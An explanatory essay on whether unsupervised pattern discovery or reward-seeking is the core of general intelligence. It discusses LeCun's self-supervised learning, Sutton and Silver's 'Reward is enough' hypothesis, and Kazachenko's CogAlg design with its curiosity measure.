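# Is unsupervised pattern recognition the core of general intelligence?

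## Three kinds of learning and the question of which is basic

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program acquires a skill from data or experience, instead of following rules written by a programmer as older programs did. Textbooks usually divide it into three kinds, according to the signal that drives the learning. In supervised learning, the program studies examples that come with the answer it should give. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at a goal. In unsupervised learning, it gets only the data, without answers or rewards, and learns which things occur together and which tend to follow others.

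Researchers have long argued about which of the three kinds of learning is basic to general intelligence, the capacity to handle many kinds of problems, including new ones. Some hold that general intelligence is the discovery of predictive patterns, and that answers and rewards are additions that direct it toward a particular task. Others hold that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so reward is basic and prediction serves it. Outsiders find the argument hard to follow, partly because the participants use the word "unsupervised" differently and often defend different claims.

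### A child, a pond and four signals

*Unsupervised learning* (Graves and Clancy, 2019), an introduction for the AI laboratory DeepMind, illustrates the kinds of learning with a toddler whose grandmother points out ducks and applauds when the child solves a puzzle. The duck example alone can illustrate all the terms.

Suppose the toddler spends an afternoon watching birds at a pond, and nobody says a word. She gets hundreds of glimpses of them. Flat bills appear with webbed feet and quacking, and thin beaks with hopping. By evening she can tell the two kinds of bird apart, though she has no name for either. This is unsupervised learning, which means finding structure in data without labels or rewards. A statistician might say she is estimating p(x), the probability of each possible sight x, with a high probability for a flat-billed bird with webbed feet and a low one for a flat-billed bird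 with talons. Programs do something similar when they sort inputs into clusters or learn to generate new inputs that resemble the old ones.

Now a duck swims halfway behind the reeds. The toddler sees its head and expects a tail, and when the duck comes out she finds out whether she was right. This is self-supervised learning, in which the learner predicts one part of its input from another, estimating p(hidden part | visible part). Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra describe the idea in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), with the examples of predicting missing words in a sentence and future frames of a video. They dislike the older term "unsupervised" for this, because the learner gets far more feedback than labels or rewards normally provide. That objection is fair, but no person wrote the feedback and no goal decides what counts as a good result, and those are the facts that matter in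 a dispute about labels and rewards. Self-supervised learning is therefore one form of unsupervised learning in the wide sense that Graves and Clancy use.

Then the grandmother arrives, points at a bird and says "duck". The child now has a pair, a sight x and a word y, and from enough such pairs she can estimate p(y | x), how likely each word is to be right for a new sight. This is supervised learning, and its drawback is that somebody has to supply the words. Graves and Clancy add that a system which learns only to produce a label is liable to ignore whatever the label does not require. A child who cared only about saying "duck" at the right moment could forget the reeds and the water, even if they might be useful to her later.

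Finally, the grandmother asks the child to find a duck, and claps when she points at one. If the child points at a goose, nothing happens. This is reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, one of its founders, told the journalist Craig Smith in *The Future of ML* that the feedback in supervised learning instructs the learner on what it should have done, while a reward only evaluates what it did. The child can't learn from the silence after the goose which bird was the duck, so she has to try another.

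*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal version. An agent, the system that makes the decisions, receives an observation at each time step t and chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment responds with the next observation and a reward Rₜ, a single number. The agent's objective is cumulative, for instance to maximize R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. So an action that earns nothing now can be the right one if it leads to reward later, as when the child walks round the pond to where the ducks are. Unlike someone who only watches, the agent also changes what it sees next through its actions.

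The names describe the training signal and are a poor guide to what happens inside the learner. Graves and Clancy give the example of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012 after supervised training on labelled pictures. Researchers found that its early layers responded to edges and textures and its later layers to things like wheels and dogs. The network discovered these patterns, including edges that nobody had labelled, because they helped it get the picture labels right, and it could reuse them on other visual tasks. So the claim that intelligence needs pattern discovery is different from the claim that it needs learning without labels, although people often confuse the two.

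The line between prediction and reward is also somewhat blurred. Prediction error is a number, as reward is, so accurate prediction could be called a goal too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Sutton in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, and Sutton replied that predicting the next word is not a goal because the prediction does not influence what comes next. This suggests a workable distinction, in which reward measures the effects of a learner's actions and prediction error measures how well its expectations match what happens. Learning is "value-free" when its objective depends on no goal, need or reward beyond prediction itself.

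Curiosity is hard to classify as either reinforcement learning or unsupervised learning. Sutton told Patel that an agent's reward should include a component for its increasing understanding of its environment, and the roboticist Sergey Levine described to Smith robots that would spend their idle hours playing with doors and cups to learn how these objects move. A robot that tries to push a cup five centimetres to the left has a goal and learns by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. But it has set the goal itself in order to learn more about cups, a purpose that advocates of unsupervised learning would share.

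### Where each kind of learning sits in a language model

A current language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, normally goes through self-supervised, supervised and reinforcement learning in that order.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. Developers split a very large amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, so a network that gets the probabilities right at every step has learned the distribution of whole texts. To predict well, the network has to learn a good deal besides grammar. LeCun and Misra illustrate this with a related method that hides words in the middle of a sentence. In their example, filling the gaps in "The (blank) chases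 the (blank) in the savanna" takes some knowledge of lions and antelopes.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good answers and train the base model to produce answers like them. The model typically still learns by predicting the next token, but the text is now chosen to show what it should say. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them. The reward may reflect which of two answers people preferred, or a mechanical check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The developers then release the model, and its weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) mostly stay fixed.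 In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed regard this freezing as the central defect of the whole approach, though Javed mentions that the programming tool Cursor does update its models from use.

Pretraining is hard to classify, and this complicates the whole dispute. On the definitions above it is self-supervised, because the text carries no labels and the hidden token is part of the data. But people wrote the text, so each next token also records what a person said in that situation. Sutton told Patel that a language model therefore learns to mimic people and does not learn what happens in the world. On his reading, pretraining looks much more like the grandmother saying "duck" than like the child watching the pond. Video of ducks would not raise the question, because a duck's next movement does not record a person's response. Both descriptions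 of pretraining are accurate, so when a language model does something impressive, one side can count it as a success for unsupervised learning and the other can attribute it to an unusually large supply of human examples.

### Three claims that people run together

"Unsupervised pattern discovery is the core of intelligence" can mean at least three things.

It can be a claim about **definition**, that to be intelligent is to discover predictive patterns, and that a system is more intelligent the better it does so. No experiment can refute a definition outright, but one can try it on hard cases, such as a system that predicts everything and never acts, or an animal that gets what it wants in many settings with only a crude picture of the world. Theorems also help. If someone proved that every agent good enough at reaching goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, the choice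 between defining intelligence by prediction and defining it by reaching goals would matter less than it seems to.

It can be a claim about **share**: most of what an intelligent system learns, it learns without labels or rewards. This claim is empirical, but testing it requires a unit for measuring how much is learned. Graves and Clancy argue for it partly on the grounds that a toddler spends the vast majority of her time exploring without instruction, and partly on the grounds that images and text are full of structure, while a label or a game score contains very little information. They infer that most of what an algorithm learns must be about the data itself. The inference is suggestive, but much of the detail in a video of a pond is the exact pattern of the ripples, which no learner needs. The richness of the data therefore puts an upper limit on how much a system could learn from it,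 but does not measure how much the system does learn. Relevant evidence for the share claim includes counts of information, studies of what infants and animals know before anybody has rewarded them for it, and measurements of how much a base model can already do.

It can also be a claim about **sufficiency**, that a system with nothing but pattern discovery would become generally intelligent. The best evidence on this comes from systems that learned from a single signal, and from controlled experiments in which researchers add labels or rewards to a pretrained model and look for abilities it didn't have before. The sufficiency claim is the easiest of these to refute, because a single important ability that prediction could never supply would be enough. That wouldn't refute the share claim, since prediction could account for 95% of what a system learns and the system might still need a reward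 to do anything with it.

### Who holds which claim

Boris Kazachenko, an independent researcher, makes the claim about definition. The Northwest AGI Forum, a discussion group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), introduced him as a long-standing figure in that community. *Cognitive Algorithm* (Kazachenko, 2024) defines general intelligence as the ability to predict from prior or adjacent input, takes pattern discovery to be its primary process, and calls supervision and reinforcement "optional task-specific add-ons". Calling them optional also commits him to something close to the claim that pattern discovery is sufficient for general intelligence.

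LeCun, a professor at New York University and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known advocate of self-supervised learning, and people often cite him for the same view. His claim is about how much of intelligence each kind of learning accounts for. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. By 2019, the news site Synced (2019) reported, he had changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised". He has never said that this kind of learning could do without the other two. He and Misra offered the working hypothesis that common sense forms the bulk of biological intelligence, and they called self-supervision one step among many. The method he described to Smith ends with supervised learning. The machine first watches vast amounts of video, and what it has learned then becomes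 the input to a classifier that is trained for the task.

Sutton told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, a definition that directly contradicts Kazachenko's. In *Reward is enough*, David Silver (who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaGo), Sutton and two others hypothesise that maximising reward in a rich enough environment would be enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including perception and language. They also say that a reward-seeking agent may learn to predict future observations along the way.

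Sutton is much closer to LeCun on how much of learning depends on reward than the public quarrel suggests. He told Patel that an agent learns its model of what its actions lead to from all its sensations, not from reward, and that reward is a "small, crucial part" of the model. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) forecasts agents that learn "predominantly from experience", but this doesn't conflict with LeCun's view, because experience in Sutton's sense is the whole stream of sensations, actions and rewards. The paper contrasts experience with data that humans produced, and an agent could learn entirely from its own experience while learning mostly by prediction.

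Many people think general intelligence needs both signals. In The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss defines it as requiring an ability to learn that works through mere exposure to sense data and also serves varying and novel goals. Patel made a more practical argument to Sutton, that pretraining lets a model make reasonable first attempts at a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Sutton rejected this, arguing that nothing can count as prior knowledge without a goal that determines what is right. But Javed, his co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, provided the model keeps learning afterwards.

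## The argument that intelligence is value-free pattern discovery

Kazachenko, the independent researcher who defines intelligence as prediction, makes the most uncompromising case for putting pattern discovery first. Others reached similar conclusions by different routes, including Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, and the mathematician Misha Gromov. But Kazachenko lays out his argument as a chain of premises, so it is easier to see where it holds and where it needs more support.

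### From prediction to patterns

The argument in *Cognitive Algorithm* starts from a definition of intelligence that includes prediction from "adjacent" as well as prior input, so it applies to space as well as time. Under this definition, a child who sees the front half of a duck and expects a back half is predicting, even though the expectation is not about the future.

Kazachenko's next premise is that planning fits the definition because it is technically self-prediction. Plans seem to concern what to do rather than what will happen, but a system with a model of its surroundings can include itself in that model and predict its own actions and their consequences.

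He describes prediction as an "interactive projection of known patterns", which means that the system extends patterns it has already found to a new place or time and works out what happens where they overlap. A child who expects a duck to come out from behind the reeds is combining what she knows about how ducks swim with what she knows about where the reeds end. Without patterns she would have nothing to project, so pattern discovery has to come before prediction, and labels and rewards become optional.

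Much of this is hard to dispute, since any prediction relies on some regularity. Kazachenko's weak step is equating pattern discovery with unsupervised learning. AlexNet found its patterns while learning from labels, and an animal that inherits some of its patterns doesn't have to discover those.

The premise about planning also leaves out how a system chooses between the futures it predicts. A smoker can confidently predict that she will light a cigarette after dinner and still plan not to. Kazachenko's system does choose between possible futures. It projects its patterns onto nearby locations, skips those where it expects nothing worth examining, and moves its sensor to the first one where it expects enough new information. That is a sensible rule for deciding where to look, but it wouldn't lead a thirsty animal to drink. Kazachenko would presumably call thirst a task-specific add-on. Whether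 such an add-on is optional depends on whether the system has to do anything besides learn.

### Comparing, clustering and comparing again

Kazachenko's design, called CogAlg, builds patterns by comparing neighbouring inputs. Suppose neighbouring sensors read 5 and 7. The smaller number, 5, is what the inputs have in common, and he calls it the match. The difference, 2, is the miss. The inputs add up to 12, while the match and the miss add up to 7, so recording the match and the miss instead of the inputs saves 5. The saving always equals the match, because for inputs a and b, with a the smaller, the total falls from a + b to a + (b − a) = b, a saving of a.

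Kazachenko regards this saving as compression, but he measures it by the magnitude of the numbers, whereas computer scientists normally count the bits a description takes up. In binary, 5 and 7 take three bits each, or six in total. The match of 5 takes three bits, the miss of 2 takes two, and recording which input was larger takes one more, so the total is still six. Kazachenko says he counts magnitude on purpose, because it represents the physical impact the system is meant to predict.

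Counting magnitude has the odd result that a partial match can score higher than an exact one. Inputs of 100 and 200 have a match of 100, while two inputs of 5 have a match of only 5. This may be reasonable for touch, where a strong signal often comes from something solid. Kazachenko points out that it doesn't work for vision, because dark objects are just as stable as bright ones. For images, he instead counts neighbouring pixels as a match if their brightness differs by less than the average amount.

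The system can also compare inputs by division. With inputs of 5 and 17, subtraction gives a match of 5 and a miss of 12. Since 5 goes into 17 three times, division raises the match to 15 and cuts the miss to 2. Division takes more computation, so the system should use it only where subtraction has already given an above-average match.

The next step is clustering. In a row of six pixels with brightness 50, 52, 51, 90, 91 and 89, the differences between neighbours are 2, 1, 39, 1 and 2, with an average of 9. Only 39 is above average, so the row splits there into a dim segment and a bright segment of three pixels each. Each segment becomes a new unit with its own length, total brightness and total difference. The next level compares these segments with those in the row below and joins the ones that match into two-dimensional blobs. Further levels compare blobs at different depths to form objects,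 and objects at different times to form processes. Lower levels also use averages fed back from higher levels as thresholds for what counts as a match. Kazachenko expects the same cycle, with more to compare at every step, to lead eventually from objects to concepts.

Kazachenko thinks neural networks do this in the wrong order. A unit first adds up its weighted inputs, and the network compares the result with a target only at the end, after much of the information about what was where has been lost. He argues that this is why networks need tens of thousands of training cycles. He also thinks text is a bad place to start. Words are labels for patterns that people found through their senses, so in his view reconstructing those patterns from words alone should be "exponentially more difficult" than building them up from pixels. Language models are strong evidence against this claim, since they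 learned a great deal about the world from text. Their success supports his view that pattern discovery is central but undermines his view of how to do it.

His own method has no comparable record of success. *Cognitive Algorithm* reports no test results, and there don't appear to be any elsewhere. Kazachenko says the code is meant to be recursive, with each level extending the operations of the one below, so "testing before it is complete is useless". The project hasn't lacked money. He has offered up to $500,000 in prizes for contributions, and the payments he lists between 2010 and 2022 total about $115,000. The blog post *CogAlg News* (2020), apparently by Todor Arnaudov, whom Kazachenko had paid several times, called the code's recent progress "cosmetic" and described the low-level step as a form of flood fill, the method a drawing program's paint-bucket tool uses to colour an area.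 Kazachenko lists flood fill as a conventional name for part of that step.

His reason for not testing CogAlg is partly sound, because existing programs already find edges and fill areas, and another that did so would prove little. But under his theory, adding levels to the hierarchy should also improve its predictions. A version with three levels should predict the next frame of a video better than a version with two, and checking that doesn't require a finished system. Until someone does, CogAlg is only a proposal and can't count as evidence for the argument that intelligence is pattern discovery.

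### What counts as a problem, and as generalisation

People who define intelligence as problem-solving might object that a system which only finds patterns hasn't solved anything. Kazachenko replies that "the only general problem is efficient search for solutions". Problems in chess, plumbing and algebra have little in common except that each requires a search for solutions.

The computation needed for search grows quickly. Comparing every pixel in a row of 1,000 with every other takes 499,500 comparisons, while comparing each pixel only with the next takes 999. A system that can't compare everything has to choose what to compare, and it will choose well if it can predict which comparisons will be useful. So problem-solving depends on prediction, which in turn depends on patterns. This is why CogAlg starts with neighbours, which tend to resemble each other, and widens the search only around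 inputs that have matched better than average.

This is a convincing account of what makes problems hard, but it assumes that the system can recognise a solution. A doctor looking for a treatment can use patterns in patient records to narrow her search, but what she is searching for depends on her wish for the patient to recover. Kazachenko's general problem is incomplete without a goal, except where the problem is simply to find patterns.

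Generalisation is easier to fit into the theory. In Kazachenko's scheme, a pattern is more general the further it keeps matching as the range of comparison grows. Two pixels on a duck's back match over a few millimetres, but the shape of a duck recurs at many ponds. Higher levels of the hierarchy search for patterns that hold over longer stretches of space and time, so the system generalises just by extending the process it applied to pixels. *Cortical trade-offs in generalist vs. specialist bias*, a blog essay about the brain, expresses the same idea: "Generalization is just another word for pattern discovery."

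Machine-learning researchers usually use the word in a more demanding sense, to mean success on cases that differ from those the system learned from. A pattern can hold over a very wide range of past experience and still fail on the next case. A child who has learned at ten ponds that animals with flat bills and webbed feet are ducks will mistake a platypus for a duck. The range a pattern has covered is evidence that it will continue, but justifying the step from past to future requires a further assumption. Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction is about this step.

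A related worry is that a system may mistake accidental patterns for real relations. In *Creating Intelligence*, a discussion on the forum of Hawkins's company Numenta, Kazachenko wrote that "all learning is compression, and all compression is clustering". Other participants objected that this is dangerous when a system learns how things are related, because early compression can turn a coincidence into a false relation. A program that keeps finding two physicists in the same articles might record that they worked together. Kazachenko answered that his system forms alternative representations, prunes those that compress the input least, and treats the rest as working hypotheses. This is reasonable, but a coincidence can also compress well. Often the best way to expose one is to intervene and see what changes. In an earlier thread on the same forum, *“Prediction” from the first principles*,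 Kazachenko, who posts there as bkaz, wrote that experiments are helpful but that "we can do science without it", which is much truer of astronomy than of medicine.

### Instinct, conditioning and curiosity

If learning doesn't need rewards, something else must explain why people look for patterns. Kazachenko's essay *Human motivation* (2012) gives three sources of motivation. Evolution supplies instincts such as fear and lust. Conditioning attaches value to whatever tends to precede something already valued, as when money becomes attractive because it buys food. Curiosity drives people to search for predictive patterns "even among initially value-free stimuli", as when a child watches ducks with no food or praise at stake. He locates curiosity mainly in the neocortex, the large outer layer of the mammalian brain, and instincts and conditioning mainly in older structures, a division neuroscientists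 can test.

Kazachenko expects curiosity to eventually displace the other motives, and thinks this has already happened in the best scientists. Although he considers reward an optional extra, he argues that people will come to value cognition through conditioning, much as they came to value money, because it is the most widely useful tool there is. Curiosity would then displace the other motives because it serves them. This doesn't contradict his view that curiosity is intrinsic to the cortex, but it means that even in his theory, a person's other values strongly influence how much pattern discovery she does.

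### Staring at a wall

Kazachenko himself points out that a learner trying to maximise match could easily succeed by staring at a blank wall, where every glimpse matches the one before. He also sees that seeking novelty instead would fail, because nothing is more novel than noise, and the learner could watch an untuned television indefinitely.

His answer is to count only the match that the learner's existing model didn't already predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wall gives a match of 100 and the model predicted 100, so the gain is 0. The television static gives almost no match and the model predicted almost none, so the gain is again about 0. At a pond, the model predicted a match of 20 and the learner finds 60, for a gain of 40. The learner will therefore go to the pond and stay until it knows ducks so well that its model predicts the full match and the gain falls to 0.

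Gromov (2016), in *Memorandum Ergo*, reaches much the same idea by imagining a bug that crawls on a leaf and can only tell green from brown. In the middle of a very large leaf, every step shows more green, and the bug learns nothing. At the edge, it can learn that a step to one side shows green and a step to the other shows brown. Following the edge is also an efficient way to learn the leaf's shape. On a screen N pixels wide, listing all the leaf's pixels takes a number of bits proportional to N², while describing its outline takes a number proportional to N log N. If N is 1,000, that is roughly a million bits against ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. Eventually the edge gets boring too, and the bug moves on to the tip or the stem. Gromov credits the underlying idea to Schmidhuber and to Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, who proposed robots that choose their behaviour to improve their own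 predictions. Researchers have since run many experiments with artificial curiosity.

Counting only new match keeps a learner from dwelling on blank walls or static, but it works less well for things that look like static until someone finds the pattern. A page of cipher text seems to match nothing, so a learner that measures its gains as it goes will abandon it, though a cryptographer may work on it for months because she has reason to think it contains a message. CogAlg is supposed to estimate what an area will yield from what similar inputs have yielded before, which works if patterns emerge gradually. Kazachenko describes his own research as "demanding the longest delay in gratification", and it isn't clear that the system he is designing would ever take up such a project.

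Trivial novelty is also a problem. A catalogue of ten thousand wallpaper designs is full of regular patterns that are new to the learner, so it gains from every page. Kazachenko could reply that a higher level would soon learn how the designs vary, after which another page would add little. That is probably true of wallpaper, but the world has a practically endless supply of other trivial regularities. The measure gives the same score to a pattern in how a disease spreads and an equally predictive pattern in the number plates of parked cars. Anyone who wants the learner to be useful will therefore have to give it a goal, though this may not matter to someone who wants knowledge for its own sake.

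### Is predictive power a value?

The answer to the wall also makes the term "value-free" harder to defend. The learner now moves its sensor to increase predictive gain over time, which looks a lot like reinforcement learning with predictive gain in place of a game score. In his talking points for the Northwest AGI Forum, Kazachenko describes projected match as the system's "fitness function", and he accepts in *Cognitive Algorithm* that any system must have one.

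So predictive power is a value, in the sense that the system acts to get more of it. Kazachenko can still claim that it is the only value a general learner needs, and that it makes no reference to food, praise or winning. A learner with this objective would study ducks whether or not they were good to eat. This narrower claim is coherent, and it distinguishes his view from the view that learning serves an outside goal. But an advocate of reward could accept the whole design as an agent with an unusual reward, and the disagreement would then be about why predictive gain should be the only thing rewarded.

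Some value also enters at the lowest level of the mechanism. Two inputs of zero are identical, yet Kazachenko gives them a match of zero, because the system ultimately predicts potential impact on the observer and a zero input has no impact. Impact is different from reward, since a blow and a caress both have it. Still, he has decided that inputs that strongly affect the observer deserve more attention than inputs that hardly affect it, and that decision doesn't follow from the data.

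### Designers, evolution and teachers

Negrinho argues in *The illusion of unsupervised learning* that unsupervised learning doesn't exist. Negrinho defines supervision as anything that steers a model in a particular direction, so people supervise a model when they collect its data or choose what kind of model to train. Even clustering, the standard example of unsupervised learning, depends on what the designer decides to measure. A program that receives only the colours of unlabelled birds on a pond will group white ducks with white swans, while one that receives their body lengths will probably separate them.

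This doesn't settle much about terminology, because even if everything is supervision, we still need a name for the difference between a child whose grandmother says "duck" and a child who is alone at the pond. It is a more serious point about where knowledge comes from, and it applies to CogAlg. Kazachenko chose pixels over text, set the system to compare neighbours first, gave it a special measure of match for vision and built in the dimensions of space. He calls the built-in dimensions a shortcut, because the core algorithm should be able to discover them unaided. Until it does, some of the system's information about the world comes from its designer. But these choices are inductive biases, assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs some, and these don't amount to labels or rewards because none of them refers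 to a particular task.

Negrinho's argument about evolution is a stronger objection. People seem to learn new tasks from very few examples, but they do it with senses and brains that natural selection shaped over a very long time, and selection for survival works much like a reward. Kazachenko largely agrees about the history. He says the brain evolved to guide the body, and pattern discovery was an "instrumental upshot, not an original purpose". He takes this as a reason not to copy the brain, which he considers a kluge. But it also means that the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence selected for results. An engineer may be able to design directly what evolution reached by selection, but Kazachenko's attempt is unfinished.

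O'Reilly's essay *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?* argues that childhood learning also involves supervision. Parents praise new words, play peekaboo and point out cars and houses in picture books. Hardly anyone gets far in higher mathematics without a teacher, and Garry Kasparov and Lee Sedol needed years of lessons and directed study to master chess and Go. The essay concludes that unsupervised learning may be a prerequisite for general intelligence but isn't its substance.

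Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Peekaboo gives a baby something to watch but doesn't provide a correct answer. The essay also mentions stories of children who grew up among wolves and couldn't talk to people afterwards, but these are folktales, and such children would have had no speech to listen to, as well as no teachers. The picture book arguably supports the other side. A toddler who needs only half a dozen named examples can probably tell cars from houses already and is just learning what to call them. Kazachenko similarly says that children become fluent only after years of directly observing the things their parents talk about.

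Gromov uses some of the same cases to argue for the opposite conclusion. His main example of learning without purpose, instruction or reinforcement is a child's first language, and he repeats stories that players such as Capablanca and Tal learned chess by watching adults. Both accounts of chess can be true, because watching may be enough to learn the rules but is plainly not enough to become world champion. Expertise is therefore a problem for the claim that pattern discovery is sufficient, at least in humans. It is less of a problem for the claim that most learning is pattern discovery, since a lesson only helps a student who can already see the board, follow the sentences and remember the last game. The first good chess openings must also have been worked out without a teacher, although the people who found them almost certainly wanted to win.

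### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

Kazachenko can answer many of these objections by saying that drives, teachers and tasks are separate from intelligence. Whether that is fair depends on his definition of intelligence. If he defines it as prediction, then anything prediction doesn't need is an add-on by definition, and the rest of the argument adds little.

He justifies this definition partly on the grounds that pattern recognition is at the core of IQ tests. In his talking points for the forum, he also complains that definitions based on the ability to perform unspecified tasks are "not constructive", presumably because an engineer can't work out from them what to build. That is a good reason to start a research programme with his definition, but a definition can be useful to engineers and still leave out part of what people mean by "intelligence".

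Hawkins gives a better-known defence of a similar definition in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). According to the review *on hawkins on intelligence*, he argues that behaviour can't be the essence of intelligence, because "You can be intelligent just lying in the dark, thinking and understanding." He thinks Alan Turing was wrong to judge machines on their behaviour, and points out that we test people's intelligence by asking them to continue a series of numbers or complete an analogy, which are tests of prediction. In his theory, prediction is the main function of the neocortex, which runs a single algorithm throughout. The example of the person in the dark is a good argument against equating intelligence with behaviour, but it does little to show that intelligence doesn't need goals, since people who lie awake thinking usually have some reason to think about one thing and not another.

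In the *"Prediction"* thread, Kazachenko credited Hawkins with the idea that intelligence is a capacity for "value-free learning". Hawkins's theory doesn't seem entirely value-free, though. *A New Framework of Intelligence*, a set of Montana State University course notes on his book, includes his claim that memory and prediction let an animal use its "old brain" more effectively. On that account, prediction serves the older brain. The book's reviewer met the same issue when building synthetic creatures at the MIT Media Lab that learned what tends to follow what. Their learning mechanism couldn't work without what the reviewer called a "Creativity Drive", which pushed the creatures to test their hypotheses.

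A participant in the thread also raised a good test case for the definition. The participant wrote that the cortex can't make effective judgements unless emotion marks things as good or bad. Kazachenko asked, "Effective for what?" The participant answered with the case of Elliot, from Rita Carter's book *Mapping the Mind*, who could no longer feel emotion after an operation to remove a brain tumour. Elliot couldn't judge anything as good or bad or choose actions that suited the situation, though his intelligence was otherwise normal.

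This is a second-hand account of a single patient, so it is weak evidence about brains, but it does show how the two definitions differ. Elliot may have lost no intelligence by Kazachenko's definition, but if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, he lost something central, because he could no longer use what he understood to achieve them. Ordinary usage is closer to Kazachenko's definition here, since even the participant who opposed him described Elliot's intelligence as normal. Still, a machine in Elliot's condition would be a poor general problem-solver.

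Gromov's argument depends less on how one defines intelligence. He conjectures that people learn languages, mathematics and chess with one simple, universal set of rules. He reasons that such a mechanism can't contain any particular practical goal, because every such goal is specific and the set of goals has no universal structure, and he concludes that "the essential mechanism of learning is goal free". On this view, goals can redirect learning but aren't needed to sustain it, just as a force can change a moving body's course but isn't needed to keep it moving. Someone may take up chess to impress her friends, but the mechanism in her brain that learns the game doesn't contain that goal.

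Gromov gives goals a secondary role and hopes that the laws of learning will eventually explain how they arise, though he admits that we have hardly an inkling of how the mechanism works. If he is right that the mechanism is universal, his argument shows that it can't have a single practical goal built into it, but it allows for one that accepts any goal, provided that goals share a common form. Gromov thinks they don't, while Sutton and Silver think they do, and that the form is a single number, the reward.

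## The argument that intelligence is the pursuit of reward

Gromov believes that practical goals have no structure in common. If he is right, nobody can build a general theory of intelligence on them. Silver, Sutton and their co-authors Satinder Singh and Doina Precup think that many different goals can be expressed as a number to maximise, and that maximising even a simple number in a complicated enough world would require most of the abilities people call intelligent.

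### Agent, environment and reward

Silver and colleagues start from a definition by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". He called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes things like muscle and money, so a crane isn't intelligent just because it can lift more than a person. The definition also makes intelligence an ability, which a person can have without using. So Hawkins's example of a person thinking in the dark doesn't contradict it, provided her thinking would help her achieve things once she got up.

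In the formal version, everything outside the agent counts as its environment. At time t the agent has a history of observations and actions, Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ. It then chooses its next action, Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where α is the rule that turns its history into an action. The environment produces the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ is a source of randomness.

If a squirrel buried a nut under an oak yesterday, that event is part of its history. Its action now is to dig there, and it then sees either the nut or bare soil, depending partly on whether a jay has taken the nut. The agent is only the part of the squirrel that decides, so the paws and stomach belong to the environment. The agent has a limited memory and has to act in real time because, as Silver and colleagues point out, a lion doesn't wait for its prey to decide whether to run.

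The agent's objective could be the sum of its rewards, their average per step, or a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. Suppose a nut is worth 5 to the squirrel now and 10 in five days, when food is scarce. If each day of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the buried nut is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. This is more than 5, so the squirrel should bury it.

This defines a problem precisely as an environment with a reward signal and a rule for adding up the rewards. The agent is the solution. Kazachenko's general problem, the search for solutions, lacked a criterion for recognising a solution, and the reward provides one. But the criterion comes from outside the agent. A mathematician who decides that a new question is worth asking has done something intelligent, but the formalism can describe her decision only as a step toward a reward that was already defined.

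### One goal, many abilities

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve one goal, maximising the reward an agent gets from its environment. Silver and colleagues illustrate it with a squirrel whose only goal is to be less hungry. To reach that goal, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It even needs some social intelligence to protect its nuts by misleading other animals about where it hid them.

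This view is attractive partly because it explains why an ability exists. A theory that treats perception as sorting images into categories can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but it leaves out the animal's reason for doing so, which is to avoid being eaten. The view also explains why the abilities work together, since they all serve the same end.

The hypothesis is that an agent pursuing a simple reward will develop abilities that nobody specifically rewarded. It would be trivial if it meant only that a designer can get any behaviour, such as naming objects correctly, by rewarding it. In Silver and colleagues' most extreme example, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a company.

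People often confuse reward-is-enough with an older claim by Sutton, the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the older claim equates "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the expected sum of a reward. That claim is about which goals a reward can express, whereas reward-is-enough is about which abilities result from pursuing one. Either could be true without the other. Perhaps no number captures what it is to be a good friend, in which case the reward hypothesis is false. Reward-is-enough could still be true, because an animal that wanted only food would still need sight, memory and cunning.

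*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* looks for the exact conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it, rather than giving a simple verdict on the older claim. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't express a goal that involves incomparable values. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music. If they scored the two equally, a slightly higher salary in medicine would make them prefer it. Many people would still be unable to rank the two, which suggests that they haven't scored the careers equally, or at all.

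Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful agent which learns by trial and error to maximise reward would, in a rich environment, acquire most or all of the abilities of general intelligence. This conjecture about how an agent could get those abilities is separate from their hypothesis about what the abilities are for, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

### Generalisation within one life

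Researchers often define generalisation as applying the solution of one problem to another, such as from recognising objects in photographs to recognising them in paintings. Silver and colleagues instead treat it as part of maximising reward in a single stream of experience. For example, a fruit-eating animal comes to a new tree every day, and may also injure itself or face a drought. Nobody marks these situations as separate tasks. To keep eating, the animal has to apply what it learned in past states to its current one.

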